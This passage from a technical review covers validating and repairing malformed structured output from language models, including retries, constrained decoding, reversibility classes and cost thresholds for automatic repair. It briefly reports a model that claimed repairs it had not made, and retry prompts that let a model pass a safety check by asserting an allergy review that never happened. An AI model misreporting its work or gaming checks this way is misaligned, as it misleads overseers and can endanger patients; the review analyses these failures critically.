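They also point out that an empty answer counts as fully true, just as a deleted document gets a perfect score. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the filter, set to a 95% target, left any text in only 9.70% to 51.40% of answers, depending on the model and the questions.

*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) gives enough detail to count what remains. For GPT-6 Luna on one set of questions, the results per 100 questions at the 95% target were roughly these:

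| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supported answers | 65 | 15 |
| Answers with an unsupported claim | 35 | 2 |
| Empty answers | 0 | 83 |

This trade-off is worthwhile if a false claim could injure someone and the user can get help elsewhere. For most everyday questions, 83 empty answers are too many.

A program can also mark an unsupported sentence instead of deleting it. *HallucinationHunter* describes a system that can do either, after linking each claim to the passages that support it. In the ibuprofen example, the program could keep the warning and add a note that the source doesn't mention warfarin, and the patient could then ask a pharmacist. Marking is riskier when the doubtful sentence is itself an instruction, such as an invented dose, because some readers will follow it despite the note. In that case, the program should withhold all the advice.

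## Asking the model again or constraining it in advance

A repair rule works only with the text that the model has already written. Two main alternatives involve the model. In a retry, the program returns a rejected output to the model for another attempt. This can recover information that a rule cannot, because the model can read the source again. In constrained decoding, the program limits what the model can write, which prevents most format errors but can also change the answer.

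### How a retry works

*Self-Correcting Structured Output in Spring AI 2.0* (Tzolov, 2026) describes the loop in Spring AI, a Java library for building AI applications. The library validates the model's answer against the schema. If validation fails, the library adds the validator's error, such as "missing required field actor", to the prompt and calls the model again, with up to three attempts by default.

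The error message matters because a model with random variation turned off tends to give the same reply to the same prompt, as *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) points out. *FOL-Proof* (2026) measured how much a message helps, using 500 translations of text into formal logic that its checker had rejected. Within three attempts, asking again without an explanation produced an acceptable translation in 4.8% of cases. Adding a short diagnosis raised this to 22.8%. When the prompt also included formulas that the checker would accept, the rate rose to 62.6%, but the model could then copy one of them without identifying its mistake.

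A retry message can also report the wrong problem. Verma's pipeline had three steps and allowed three retries at each, and 948 of 973 runs finished. But 354 of the 1,101 retry messages reported only the parsing error caused by a markdown fence, not the schema violation inside the fence. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran out of attempts on 24 steps, each time because a text field was too long. The field was too long from the first attempt, but in 23 of the 24 cases the model received only one message about length before its last attempt.

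Verma suggests removing the fence before writing the retry message, though the study didn't test this. Removing the fence is harmless, and the model could then use its retries to fix the remaining error. With retries, Haiku needed 9.36 model calls for each completed run, compared with three if every step had succeeded on the first attempt.

### What another attempt can recover

If an order for fries lacks its quantity, a rule can only insert a default, but a model that receives the customer's sentence along with the error can find the word "two" in it. A model can also reread a patient's notes to complete a cut-off list of allergies, or check whether "1,500" comes from a German document and so means 1.5. This works only if the retry prompt includes the source and the source contains the answer. If the customer never gave a quantity, the message "missing required field" pushes the model to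 invent one.

A model that rewrites the whole output can also spoil fields that were correct. A narrower retry lets the model change only the field that failed. *ContractRL* (2026) does this for tool calls with small patches that add a missing field or replace a value. In the food order, a patch could add the quantity without changing the item. The validator checks each patch against the current object and the schema before the next attempt. A patch that doesn't apply uses up an attempt, and the program doesn't run the call. Patching works less well if fields depend on each other, as in a meal plan where replacing one food changes the calorie total.

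*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) uses different instructions for the two kinds of correction. If an exam question is sound but its JSON is broken, the prompt tells the model to keep the wording and change only the format. If the question itself is faulty, the model may revise it. The system discards a question after three failed retries. However, models given the same kind of instruction to preserve content still changed or lost material text in Venkateshmurthy's test of document repair. A program can compare the old and new fields and reject any change that the error didn't call for.

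### Passing the check without fixing the content

The message shows the model how to pass the check, but an output that passes may still be wrong. In *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, the safety flags accept only "true". A model that writes "false" receives a prompt naming the field and the rule it broke. It can then pass only by recording that someone checked the patient's allergies or drug interactions, whether or not anyone did.

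In that study, retries raised the share of the 960 outputs that met the schema from 89.0% to 99.0%, and a third retry added nothing. Many of the errors were probably harmless, such as "BD" where the schema required "BID" (both mean twice a day). But the study didn't assess clinical correctness, so some records could have passed because a retry replaced a correct value with a wrong one. Telling a model that its output is too long carries a similar risk. If it has to shorten "Refund every item except the gift cards", it may drop the exception, just as a truncation rule would.

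Asking the model what it changed doesn't solve the problem, because its answer can be wrong. *ReadingMachine* (2026) describes a system that uses a model to summarize large collections of documents. When asked to revise themes that had failed a check, the model repeatedly returned the same themes. When it also had to explain its repairs, it sometimes reported changes it had not made. Running the check again reveals unchanged themes, but it doesn't reveal a value of "true" that is incorrect.

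### Constrained decoding step by step

Constrained decoding works as follows:

1. Before the model starts, the software turns the schema into a grammar, which specifies the tokens that may come next at every point.
2. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token it knows.
3. The software masks the tokens that would break the grammar, which means it sets their probability to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and chooses the next token from these.

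Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, give the general formula. If *p(t)* is the model's probability for token *t*, and *V* is the set of tokens that the grammar permits at this point, the new probability of a permitted token is

*p(t)* / Σ<sub>*s* ∈ *V*</sub> *p(s)*.

Suppose a customer wants two portions of fries, and the model has just written `"quantity": `. The schema requires a number, but the model is likely to write `"two"`.

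| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Opening quotation mark | 70% | 0% |
| 1 | 15% | 50% |
| 2 | 12% | 40% |
| Any other digit | 3% | 10% |

If the software picks the most likely permitted token, the order will be for one portion. Without the constraint, the model would probably have written "two". The validator would have rejected it, but a good conversion rule or a retry could have produced 2. Masking blocks the word "two" without converting it to 2, so the software picks from the tokens that remain.

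Commercial versions enforce only part of a schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for this feature in Claude, lists minimum and maximum values and text lengths as unsupported, so the limit of 10 portions would still need a validator. A refusal or an answer that hits the token limit can also break the schema, so Tzolov recommends combining constraints with retries when the receiving program can't tolerate format errors.

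Constraining the output usually takes less time than retrying. *Inference for Reasoning Models* found that a JSON constraint slowed two models by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27, whereas a retry requires at least one more call to the model.

### A repair that leaves no original

In the example above, the constraint acts like a coercion rule that runs while the model is writing. A coercion rule, however, receives the broken text and can store it. With constrained decoding, the model never writes "two", so even a complete log of its output contains only 1.

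*Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026) describes errors that a constraint would have hidden. When GPT-4o-mini wrote electronic circuits as JSON, three outputs (2.0%) failed the schema check. Two used component types the schema didn't permit, a relay and a Zener diode (a diode often used to regulate voltage). The system was designed to leave these errors unrepaired, so its developers learned that the model was using parts they had not provided for. A constraint would have forced the model to write a permitted type instead, and the circuit might have passed with the wrong part.

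Missing information causes the same problem. An insurance file may not contain enough information to decide whether to approve a claim, but a constrained model still has to write one of the permitted statuses. This is another reason to permit "unknown".

Software could leave a trace of the constraint by logging the share of probability it masked, which was 70% in the food order. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) measured this share for the first token when small models chose a tool. In an exploratory analysis, the masked share strongly predicted harm from the constraint above about 48%, but not below. The threshold may differ for other models and tasks, but a high share would still be a good reason to check an output that otherwise looks normal.

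### The Constraint Tax study

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested how enforcing a schema affects small models. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) each answered 1,000 generated problems under five conditions, for 15,000 outputs in total. The problems included arithmetic, simple logic and tracking who holds an object. The main comparison is between asking for JSON in the prompt and enforcing a schema that contains only the answer.

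| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs | 61.5% | 100% |
| Correct answers | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Valid and correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The third row shows why a developer might not notice the loss. Without enforcement, many correct answers were in invalid JSON, so a program that accepted only valid outputs would have received almost as few correct answers as with the schema. A repair that recovered every correct answer from the invalid outputs without changing its content would have raised the usable share from 12.0% to 19.7%. On the arithmetic problems, 32.2% of the answers were correct but only 3.3% were usable, and enforcing the schema raised the usable share to 5.3%.

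One model, SmolLM2-1.7B, became more accurate under the constraint. It did poorly when the prompt only asked for JSON, and its accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points, to 18.7%, when Ray enforced the schema. Its valid-but-wrong rate also rose, by 37.4 points, because many outputs that had been invalid became valid wrong answers.

The calendar task isolates the constraint's effect on content, because all outputs were valid with and without the constraint. Qwen2.5-1.5B received 200 requests to schedule a meeting and had to write a tool call with the date, time, duration, attendee and topic. With the constraint, correct calls fell from 91.5% to 48.0%. In one case, the request was for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, but the model's call specified 180 minutes. Every other detail that Ray checked was right, and a calendar would have accepted the call.

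All 104 incorrect calls under the enforced schema had a wrong duration, and 102 had no other error. This suggests a specific fault in how the model, schema and decoder handled that number, not a general loss of understanding. Ray doesn't identify the cause, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how another schema would perform. The drop does show that a serious fault can occur even when every output is valid.

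As a control, Ray took the answers the model had written without enforcement and had a program put them into the required object. The share of correct calls stayed at 91.5%. This is expected when a program copies valid answers unchanged, but it rules out the object's format as the cause of the errors. In a smaller test of four models, 40.7% of answers were correct when the model solved the problem first and the answer was packaged afterwards, compared with 26.8% when the schema applied from the start.

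### Constraints that did little harm

In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) found that constraints helped models of a similar size. Five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters did 14 tasks, such as extracting data from a receipt. With XGrammar, one of the two constraint tools in the study, every output was valid. Llama-3.2-1B's average content score rose from 0.771 to 0.986, and no model's score fell.

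Part of this gain came only from correcting the format. Two models had written the receipt's prices as text, such as "$4.98", and scored zero on that task although the amounts were right. A safe conversion rule would also have fixed those answers. The constraint could not add missing content. On a task that required a web search and an email, the smallest model requested only the search, with or without the constraint, because the schema accepted a single call. Another model included both calls under the constraint and received full marks, even though the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

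*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports tool-call tests on three larger models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid calls, and enforcing the schema left their share of correct calls unchanged, at 55.5% and 54.5%. For Qwen3-8B, enforcing the schema raised valid calls from 84.5% to 100% and correct calls from 52.0% to 57.5%. If all the correct calls were also valid, the valid-but-wrong rate rose from 32.5% to 42.5%, which means about two thirds of the newly valid calls were wrong.

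The same Llama model did much worse under a constraint on school mathematics problems:

| Model | No format requested | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

One possible explanation is that mathematics takes several steps, which a strict format can disrupt, whereas the tool-call test mostly requires choosing a function and copying values. But this doesn't explain Ray's calendar task, where the request stated the duration.

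In these results, most of the harm comes from enforcing the format, whereas Lee and colleagues found that most of it comes from asking for the format. Across six open-weight models (models anyone can download), asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Their study covers more models, tasks and formats, so it is better evidence about the typical case. The Llama result shows how far a single model can depart from the average. Lee and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to tool calls, where a constraint can determine which answers are possible, not just how the model writes them.

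### Constraints on whether to act

Constraining a model's output can make it worse at declining to choose a tool. In Lee's tool-choice study, three Qwen3 models received requests with a list of ten tools and could write only a tool's name or "None". With this constraint, they chose the right tool more often in both English and Korean. But when none of the tools fitted, they became worse at declining in four of the six combinations of model and language, and did not clearly improve in any. For the smallest model in English, correct refusals fell from 65.0% to 35.5%, although "None" was always available.

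In Lee's comparison with unconstrained one-line answers, the constraint did improve some refusals. Of the 698 responses that changed from wrong to right, 545 had previously contained no readable answer. So most of the improvement came from producing an answer where there had been none, which a fallback default also does.

A constraint can stop tool calls completely. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) gave models questions that required a search. Six open-weight models with 20 to 397 billion parameters always used a tool when no schema was in force, and never did when the software also enforced a JSON schema. Li and colleagues found that the Qwen models start a tool call with a marker that begins with an angle bracket, which the JSON grammar blocked. Instructions and extra training didn't help, because the software applies the grammar after the model has calculated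 its probabilities.

Most answers still satisfied the schema, but some contained empty lists, and one gave "Simulated Web Search Results" as a buyer's background. When the researchers let the model call its tools first and enforced the schema only on the final answer, tool use returned to 100% and every answer was valid. This removes the conflict between tool use and the schema but needs a second model call.

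### Model size and training

Ray's results suggest that larger models lose a smaller share of their correct answers when forced to follow a schema. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters lost about 82%, 63% and 39%. The smallest model's loss was the smallest in percentage points (11.9, compared with 20.0 and 15.3) because it had few correct answers to lose. Lee's tool-choice study shows a similar pattern in English, where correct refusals fell by 29.5 points in the smallest model and 8.8 in the largest. Small models may have less capacity to solve a problem and follow a format at the same time, though neither study tests this directly.

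Size is not the only factor. GPT-5.4-mini kept using its tools in Li and colleagues' test, while an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters stopped. In *The Format Tax*, Qwen3-32B lost 12.7 points on competition mathematics with enforced JSON, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast improved slightly. GPT-5.4-nano also did well with JSON, but it lost 59.4 points on the same problems with enforced XML, another data format, often writing placeholders instead of working out the answer. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training on structured output covered mainly JSON.

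None of these studies measures the effect on the strongest models listed in Anthropic's documentation, such as Claude Fable 5.1, so Ray's numbers are not an estimate for them. There is some reason to expect a smaller loss. Anthropic applies the grammar only to the final answer and leaves the model's thinking unconstrained. In *The Format Tax*, letting open-weight models answer freely and reformat afterwards significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Anthropic's documentation doesn't compare accuracy with and without constraints, but a developer can do so by running the same requests both ways and counting the correct actions in each case.

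## Which failures should never be repaired automatically

A repair rule costs almost nothing to run, while a retry takes another model call and a person's attention costs more still. Developers will therefore want to use rules wherever they are safe. These questions, asked in order, separate the failures that a rule can fix from those that need another response:

1. Does the broken output allow only one reading, as far as its later use is concerned? If so, repair it and log the change.
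2. If not, does an independent source settle the value? If so, copy the value from that source and record where it came from.
3. If nothing settles the value, any repair is a guess. Can someone undo the action that follows? If not, don't repair.
4. If someone can undo it, will the recipient see that the value has changed? If not, don't repair. If so, compare the expected cost of the repair with that of the best alternative.

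Suppose a model requests a refund of 45 but leaves out the currency, and the shop sells in both euros and dollars. If the order record shows that the customer paid in euros, the program can copy the currency from there. If the record is unavailable, the program should stop, because inserting "euros" would be a guess and the shop can't get the money back without the customer's help.

Suppose a model files a draft blog post under "Travel tips", but the only permitted categories are "Travel" and "Advice". A rule picks "Travel" and shows the editor the original wording beside it. The editor can quickly change the category, so this guess may be worth making.

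A source is independent only if the model's mistake can't have affected it, as with the shop's order record. Another field in the same output usually isn't independent, because a model that read the wrong order may have copied both the currency and the country from it, and the two would be consistent despite the mistake.

Knowing that a value is wrong is also not enough to correct it when more than one alternative remains. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) makes this point about models that decide whether to use a tool. If a model can only call the tool or not call it, switching from the wrong choice always leads to the right one, but if it can also ask for clarification or decline, it may switch to another wrong choice. Similarly, once a rule has ruled out "approved", the answer must be "rejected" if that is the only other status, but choosing it is a guess if "pending" is also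 possible.

### Whether someone can undo the action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts AI agents' tool calls into five classes by what it takes to reverse them.

| Class | Effect of the call | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | It changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
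| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit authorization |

Exact restoration requires that the system has a full record of the earlier state, that the agent can write it back without anyone's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the changed version. An email sent to a customer fails the last requirement even if the company can delete its own copy, so it belongs in R4. Calls that the classifier doesn't recognize also go into R4.

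An undo command does not guarantee a clean recovery. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a saved copy worked whenever nobody else had edited the file, but it erased the later work in all eight cases where someone had. A merge that compared the versions kept the later work if it was in a different paragraph, and otherwise left the file for a person to resolve. Silent repairs are therefore harder to undo than visible ones, because other people keep building on the result until somebody notices the error.

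The developer should classify the repaired call, because changing an argument can change the class. For example, a rule that corrects a misspelled address can turn an internal note into a disclosure if the corrected address belongs to someone outside the company.

These classes are judgments that people can disagree about. One of the paper's authors, working mostly from AI suggestions, rated 148 tools and matched the draft class for only 75. Of the other 73 ratings, 67 were higher than the draft. When a call's class is unclear, it makes sense to use the stricter class.

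### Comparing the costs

For guesses that remain, a simple rule compares repair with its best alternative, such as a retry. Let *p* be the chance that the repair gives a wrong result and *q* the chance that the alternative does. Let *L* be the loss from a wrong result and *c* the cost of the alternative. Repair only if

*p* × *L* < *c* + *q* × *L*.

Dividing by *L* gives the threshold for *p*:

*p* < *q* + *c* / *L*.

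Suppose a wrong result costs €200, a retry costs €0.05, and the retry gives a wrong result 0.5% of the time. The expected cost of the retry is €0.05 + €1.00 = €1.05, so a repair is cheaper only if it is wrong less than 1.05 / 200 = 0.525% of the time, or about once in 190 cases.

Nearly all of that threshold comes from the retry's own error rate, since saving five cents adds only 0.025 percentage points. If a wrong result cost €1 instead, as a badly chosen blog category might, the threshold would be 5.5%. When the possible loss is large, a repair has to be about as accurate as the alternative, however cheap it is.

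The formula assigns the same harm to a wrong result whichever method produced it. This makes repair look better than it is if the recipient would treat a repaired value as the model's own answer and check it less carefully.

Research on when to pass a decision to a person uses the same reasoning. If the person is always right, *q* is zero and the threshold is *c* / *L*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that only this threshold minimizes the expected cost if the probabilities are accurate. In an example from *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), an answer has a 30% chance of being faulty, so a review is worthwhile if it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 40%.

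How likely an automatic repair must be to be right depends heavily on the ratio between the two costs. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), sending a support ticket to the wrong team costs five times as much as having a person sort it, so automatic routing is worthwhile if it has at least an 80% chance of being right. In the €200 example, a repair needs more than a 99.475% chance.

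### Why *p* is usually unknown

A developer rarely has a usable estimate of *p* for a new kind of failure. Someone who writes a rule after seeing three broken outputs has tested it on only three cases. Even if 100 checked repairs contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%, nearly six times the threshold of 0.525%. The developer would need to check about 570 repairs and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below the threshold.

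Those cases must also resemble future ones. New failures often appear after a change of model, prompt or schema, when old test results are least reliable. And if a model omits the currency mainly for foreign customers, a rule that inserts the domestic currency will be wrong far more often than it would be across all the shop's sales.

Using the model's own confidence doesn't solve this. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it passed the decision to a person. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% and a true accuracy of 78%. But its estimate was 38 percentage points too low in one set of loan decisions and 27 points too high in one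 set of decisions about toxic comments.

Some systems correct for this before they apply a threshold. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) uses Chow's rule, a 1970 formula for deciding when to withhold an answer, in an agent that queries clinical databases. It first calibrates the agent's estimates, adjusting them to match how often the agent's answers are right. Calibration requires answers that somebody has already checked, which a developer doesn't have for a new failure. Without them, the developer should assume that *p* is above the threshold when the possible loss is large.

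### Failures to exclude

The table lists failures that a rule should never repair from the broken output alone. The list is based on the questions and the cost rule above, not on a study, and the examples are invented.

| Failure | Reason | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal that a rule would turn into content | The model gave no answer | Law: "I can't say that the tenant is liable" becomes "liable" | Return the refusal as a status of its own |
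| A missing required fact | Any permitted value could be right | Lending: an application has no income, and a rule enters 0 | Retry with the source, then return "unknown" or stop |
| An out-of-range dose or payment | The number is evidence of an error, and the limit is not the intended value | Payroll: an annual salary of 52,000 in a monthly field becomes the maximum of 10,000 | Hold the payment and show a person the original number |
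| An uncertain identity or recipient | The closest match may be a different person | Banking: a client has the same name as another client | Ask for a second identifier |
| An unknown unit | The same number means different amounts | Air freight: a crate weighs "1200", in kilograms or pounds | Look up the unit in the shipping record, or reject the entry |
| Conflicting duplicates | Choosing the first or last value is arbitrary | Accounting: one supplier has two account numbers | Return both, mark the conflict and block payment |
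| A lost negation or condition | The remaining text can reverse or widen an instruction | Investment: "Sell if the price falls below 40" becomes "Sell" | Restore the full text from the source, or withhold it |
| An incomplete safety list | Readers treat a missing entry as safe | Chemical storage: a list of substances to keep away from bleach breaks off after the first | Mark the list as incomplete and don't use it to clear anything |
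| Any guess before an irreversible act | Nobody can correct the result afterwards | Public relations: a rule supplies the missing release date of a confidential announcement | Show an authorized person the original and the proposed change |

"Never" applies to repair rules that have only the broken output to work from. If the employment contract gives a monthly salary of 4,333, a program can copy that number from the contract. A rule can also remove a trailing comma from a payment request, because the request has only one possible reading with or without the comma.

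The last row is stricter than the cost rule, which would permit a guess before an irreversible act if *p* were low enough. We rarely know *p* well enough to rely on that exception. Waghmare and Sufi's policy also requires authorization for irreversible actions, whether or not the output was repaired.

Refusals are often easy to detect. Anthropic gives safety refusals their own stop reason, and from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, the response can also include a category, such as cyber or bio, and an explanation. Programs should use the category because the wording of the explanation may change. But a model that declines because a document is missing may still return a normal stop reason, so the schema should include a way to record that the model couldn't answer.

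When a system rejects an action, it should state clearly what did not happen. Yang and colleagues built this into INTACT, their tool for protecting commands from being changed before they run. If INTACT can't deliver a command exactly as the model wrote it, it rejects the command and reports to the model what it did not run and why. Their measurements support this caution. In one coding tool, 80.7% of the commands in which the software had changed backslashes did the wrong thing with no reported error. A general-purpose fix, putting new quotation marks around every argument, corrected only 3 of 30 faults that the researchers had introduced.

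Models can often correct an error once they know about it. In *StateMirror* (2026), coding agents received a warning before a faulty tool call ran, and they corrected 95 of 100 calls. The rate ranged from 84% to 100% across agents. This is encouraging for errors that an agent can investigate, but not for facts missing from the source.

### What can justify changing the content

A rule can sometimes change content safely because the task supplies the missing information. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model translates a problem from ordinary language into a formal specification, which a solver then solves. Suppose the problem says that a guest may have soup or salad, "but not both". The model may write a logical "or", which is also true if the guest has both. The words "but not both"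 rule this out, so the system can replace the logical "or" with an exclusive "or" without calling the model again.

It does so only when it can match each sentence of the problem with a statement in the specification. To be accepted, the changed specification must also parse, keep the required vocabulary, contain no contradiction and have fewer detected errors than before. Weaker hints in the wording can accompany a request for a correction but can't trigger one.

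The system also treats a plain "either … or" as exclusive unless the sentence adds "or both". This is less safe, because "either" alone can be inclusive or exclusive. A job advertisement that asks for either a degree or five years' experience doesn't exclude people who have both. An explicit "but not both" is good evidence that the meaning is exclusive.

For most other repairs, a model writes the new version and the system decides whether to keep it. Across all tests, the system broke 110 of 8,528 correct specifications (1.3%). When a model reviewed and rewrote its own work without these checks, it broke 1,006 of 8,559 (11.8%). These figures measure the whole system, so they don't give an error rate for the "but not both" rule. In the logic tests with two Claude models, the acceptance test rejected 94.6% of the rewrites that would have made a correct answer wrong.

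The easiest way to make an impossible planning problem solvable is to delete one of its goals, so Vaccarino and colleagues reject any rewrite with fewer goals than the original. They also let the number of objects change only towards a number stated in the problem. This part of the test would be useful in many other repair steps. For example, a program that repairs orders or safety instructions could reject any repair that removes an item or a condition.

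The test can miss a condition that the model left out of its first version, because the specification may still run normally. For some changes that turn an undecided question into a definite answer, the system asks the model to write a second specification from scratch and checks whether the two agree. But the same model can repeat its mistake. On one set of 500 logic problems, three attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed on only seven, although about 23% of its first answers were wrong.

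The system in *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization* searches a codebase with Datalog programs. It has a rule that renames variables that clash with reserved words. The rule needs no information from the task, because renaming a variable doesn't change the result as long as every occurrence is changed and the new name isn't already in use. The system sends parsing errors that have no such fix back to the model.

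The system also corrects some programs that parse but have search arguments in the wrong order. To find text containing a keyword, a program must put the keyword first in Datalog's `contains` function. Models often put it second, so the program runs but finds nothing. Swapping the arguments changes what the program computes, although the paper describes its corrections as preserving meaning. The swap preserves only what the model very probably intended, so it needs stronger evidence than a renaming does. When the system is unsure, it reports the problem to the model and leaves the program unchanged.

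If a search still finds nothing, the system runs altered versions to find out why. For example, it may replace an exact name with a partial match. It shows the results to the model but never uses them as the answer. Because an empty result may be correct, the model decides whether to revise the search. A developer could also use trial repairs of other outputs as clues for the next attempt.

A test on 25 queries shows how much validation and repair helped two older models, before the developers added these trial searches.

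| | Programs that ran | Queries with every correct location found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, without | 73.6% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Max, with | 84.1% | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without | 89.4% | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with | 94.7% | 44% |

More of Claude's programs ran, but Claude did not find all the correct locations any more often than before. The test is small and combines rule-based fixes with messages to the model, so it doesn't show that the fixes alone doubled Qwen's success.

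A content repair is safest when the program has the right answer before the model writes anything. In *AnchorSIPS*, Oliveira, Fong and colleagues (2026) created 10,000 artificial interviews about early signs of psychosis. For each interview, a program first set the patient's symptoms, the intended meaning of every answer and the final diagnosis, and the model only put the patient's answers into words.

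If the plan says a patient doesn't have a symptom but the text no longer denies it, a rule restores the exact answer "No." For other faulty answers, the program inserts the planned answer if a rewrite fails. Neither repair is a guess, because the plan defines the intended output. But the plan helps only when the validator detects a problem, and smaller departures from the planned meaning trigger warnings, not repairs.

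The same method would work for a payment reminder. The amount and the due date come from a database, and the model writes a letter that includes them. If the letter gives a different amount, a rule can replace it with the one from the database.

Oliveira and colleagues had no such plan when they asked other models to read the finished interviews and fill in a form. Their software repaired malformed JSON and converted text such as "true" to the matching value, but it could not recover the intended value of an empty field. Filling the gaps with the dataset's correct answers would have invalidated the test. Two of the seven models left much of the form empty, and the researchers reported those two models' results separately.

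### Keeping partial work without completing it

Refusing to repair outputs automatically can throw away useful work. If a model extracts 40 fields from a lease and one date is missing, rejecting the output discards 39 fields that may be correct. A retry could also introduce new errors into those fields. Asking a person each time is no better if the requests are constant. Waghmare and Sufi used recordings of earlier agent runs to test a policy of requiring approval before any action that isn't exactly reversible. The policy would have triggered 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs.

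The exclusions above are much narrower than that policy, because they apply only to outputs that have failed a check. They also don't require a program to discard the rest of an output. It can return a partial result, which contains the usable fields and states what is missing:

`{"status": "partial", "missing": ["end_date"], "data": {"tenant": "R. Osei", "start_date": "2026-03-01"}}`

A completed result looks like this:

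`{"tenant": "R. Osei", "start_date": "2026-03-01", "end_date": "2027-02-28"}`

The rule assumes that the lease lasts a year. Many do, but a program that sends renewal notices will treat the date as if it came from the contract. With the partial result, the program can still file the lease under the tenant's name, but it has to hold the renewal notice until someone supplies the date. Putting the fields inside `data` adds some protection, because a program written for complete records will fail when it looks for `end_date` in the usual place, so it can't ignore the mark.

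Partial results work best when the parts don't depend on each other. If one of 100 salary payments has an invalid account number, the company can pay the other 99 employees and report the payment it held back. But a single bank transfer without a recipient can't be partly carried out.

A program can use an incomplete safety list to block something, but not to approve it. For example, if a patient's allergy list is incomplete, the program can still block a drug that is on the list, but it can't approve a drug just because the list omits it.

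Anthropic's sample code includes an alternative to the truncation notice for prose that stops too early. The program can ask the model to continue, then join the two parts. This is reasonable for an essay, although the model may repeat or skip something at the join. A tool call that breaks off still needs a new request with a higher limit.

A partial result also makes guessing harder to justify. If the program can keep 39 fields and ask about only one, the alternative to guessing takes less work. This lowers *c*, so the repair has to be more accurate to be worthwhile.

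## How repaired outputs affect the people and systems that rely on them

Marking a value as missing or doubtful protects people only if whoever receives the mark acts on it. The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, which tests SilentGuard, a system that checks the data tools return to an AI agent and withholds values it can show to be faulty. The study compares SilentGuard with automatic repair of the same data. Both methods act on tool data, not on text a model has written, so the results apply to output repair only by analogy. In both settings, though, software that finds a faulty value can repair it, pass it on with a warning or withhold it.

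### Repair and withholding compared

A database's API can ignore part of a request and still report success. In the study's main benchmark, an agent might ask a catalogue of 400 records how many tumour samples passed quality control. If the catalogue ignores the word "tumour", it returns the count of all samples that passed, which looks like a normal answer.

The harness detects such faults with extra queries. Suppose the catalogue reports that 120 tumour samples passed, 120 other samples passed, and 120 samples passed in total. The first two counts should add up to the third, so at least one is wrong. If a count fails this test twice, SilentGuard withholds it, and the agent may report only counts that have passed it.

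The researchers compared this with automatic repair, in which the harness recounts by other routes. If a route passes its own check, the harness releases the new number and marks it as verified. Repair did well on the six kinds of fault that the researchers had designed it for. These are averages for seven open-weight models:

| | Wrong | Correct | No number given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
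| Withholding | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |
| Automatic repair | 3.0% | 57.3% | 39.7% |

The researchers then froze the method and wrote six new kinds of fault. They ran the harness without a model on 36 tasks for each kind, 216 in all. Each cell gives the number of wrong, correct and unknown answers.

| New fault | No check | Withholding | Automatic repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text filter also matches related words | 32 / 4 / 0 | 32 / 4 / 0 | 32 / 4 / 0 |
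| A "not" filter leaves out records with an empty field | 0 / 36 / 0 | 0 / 36 / 0 | 0 / 36 / 0 |
| Part of the database doesn't respond | 20 / 16 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 36 | 34 / 2 / 0 |
| Records with several tags count more than once | 36 / 0 / 0 | 21 / 0 / 15 | 36 / 0 / 0 |
| Paging skips records that tie in the sort order | 9 / 27 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 36 | 0 / 36 / 0 |
| The search index lacks some records | 35 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 35 | 0 / 1 / 35 |
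| All six kinds together | 132 / 84 / 0 | 53 / 41 / 122 | 102 / 79 / 35 |

The check rejected 122 results. Repair left 35 of those unanswered and released new numbers for the other 87, more than half of which were wrong. Of the 102 wrong answers after repair, 49 were repairs that the harness had marked as verified.

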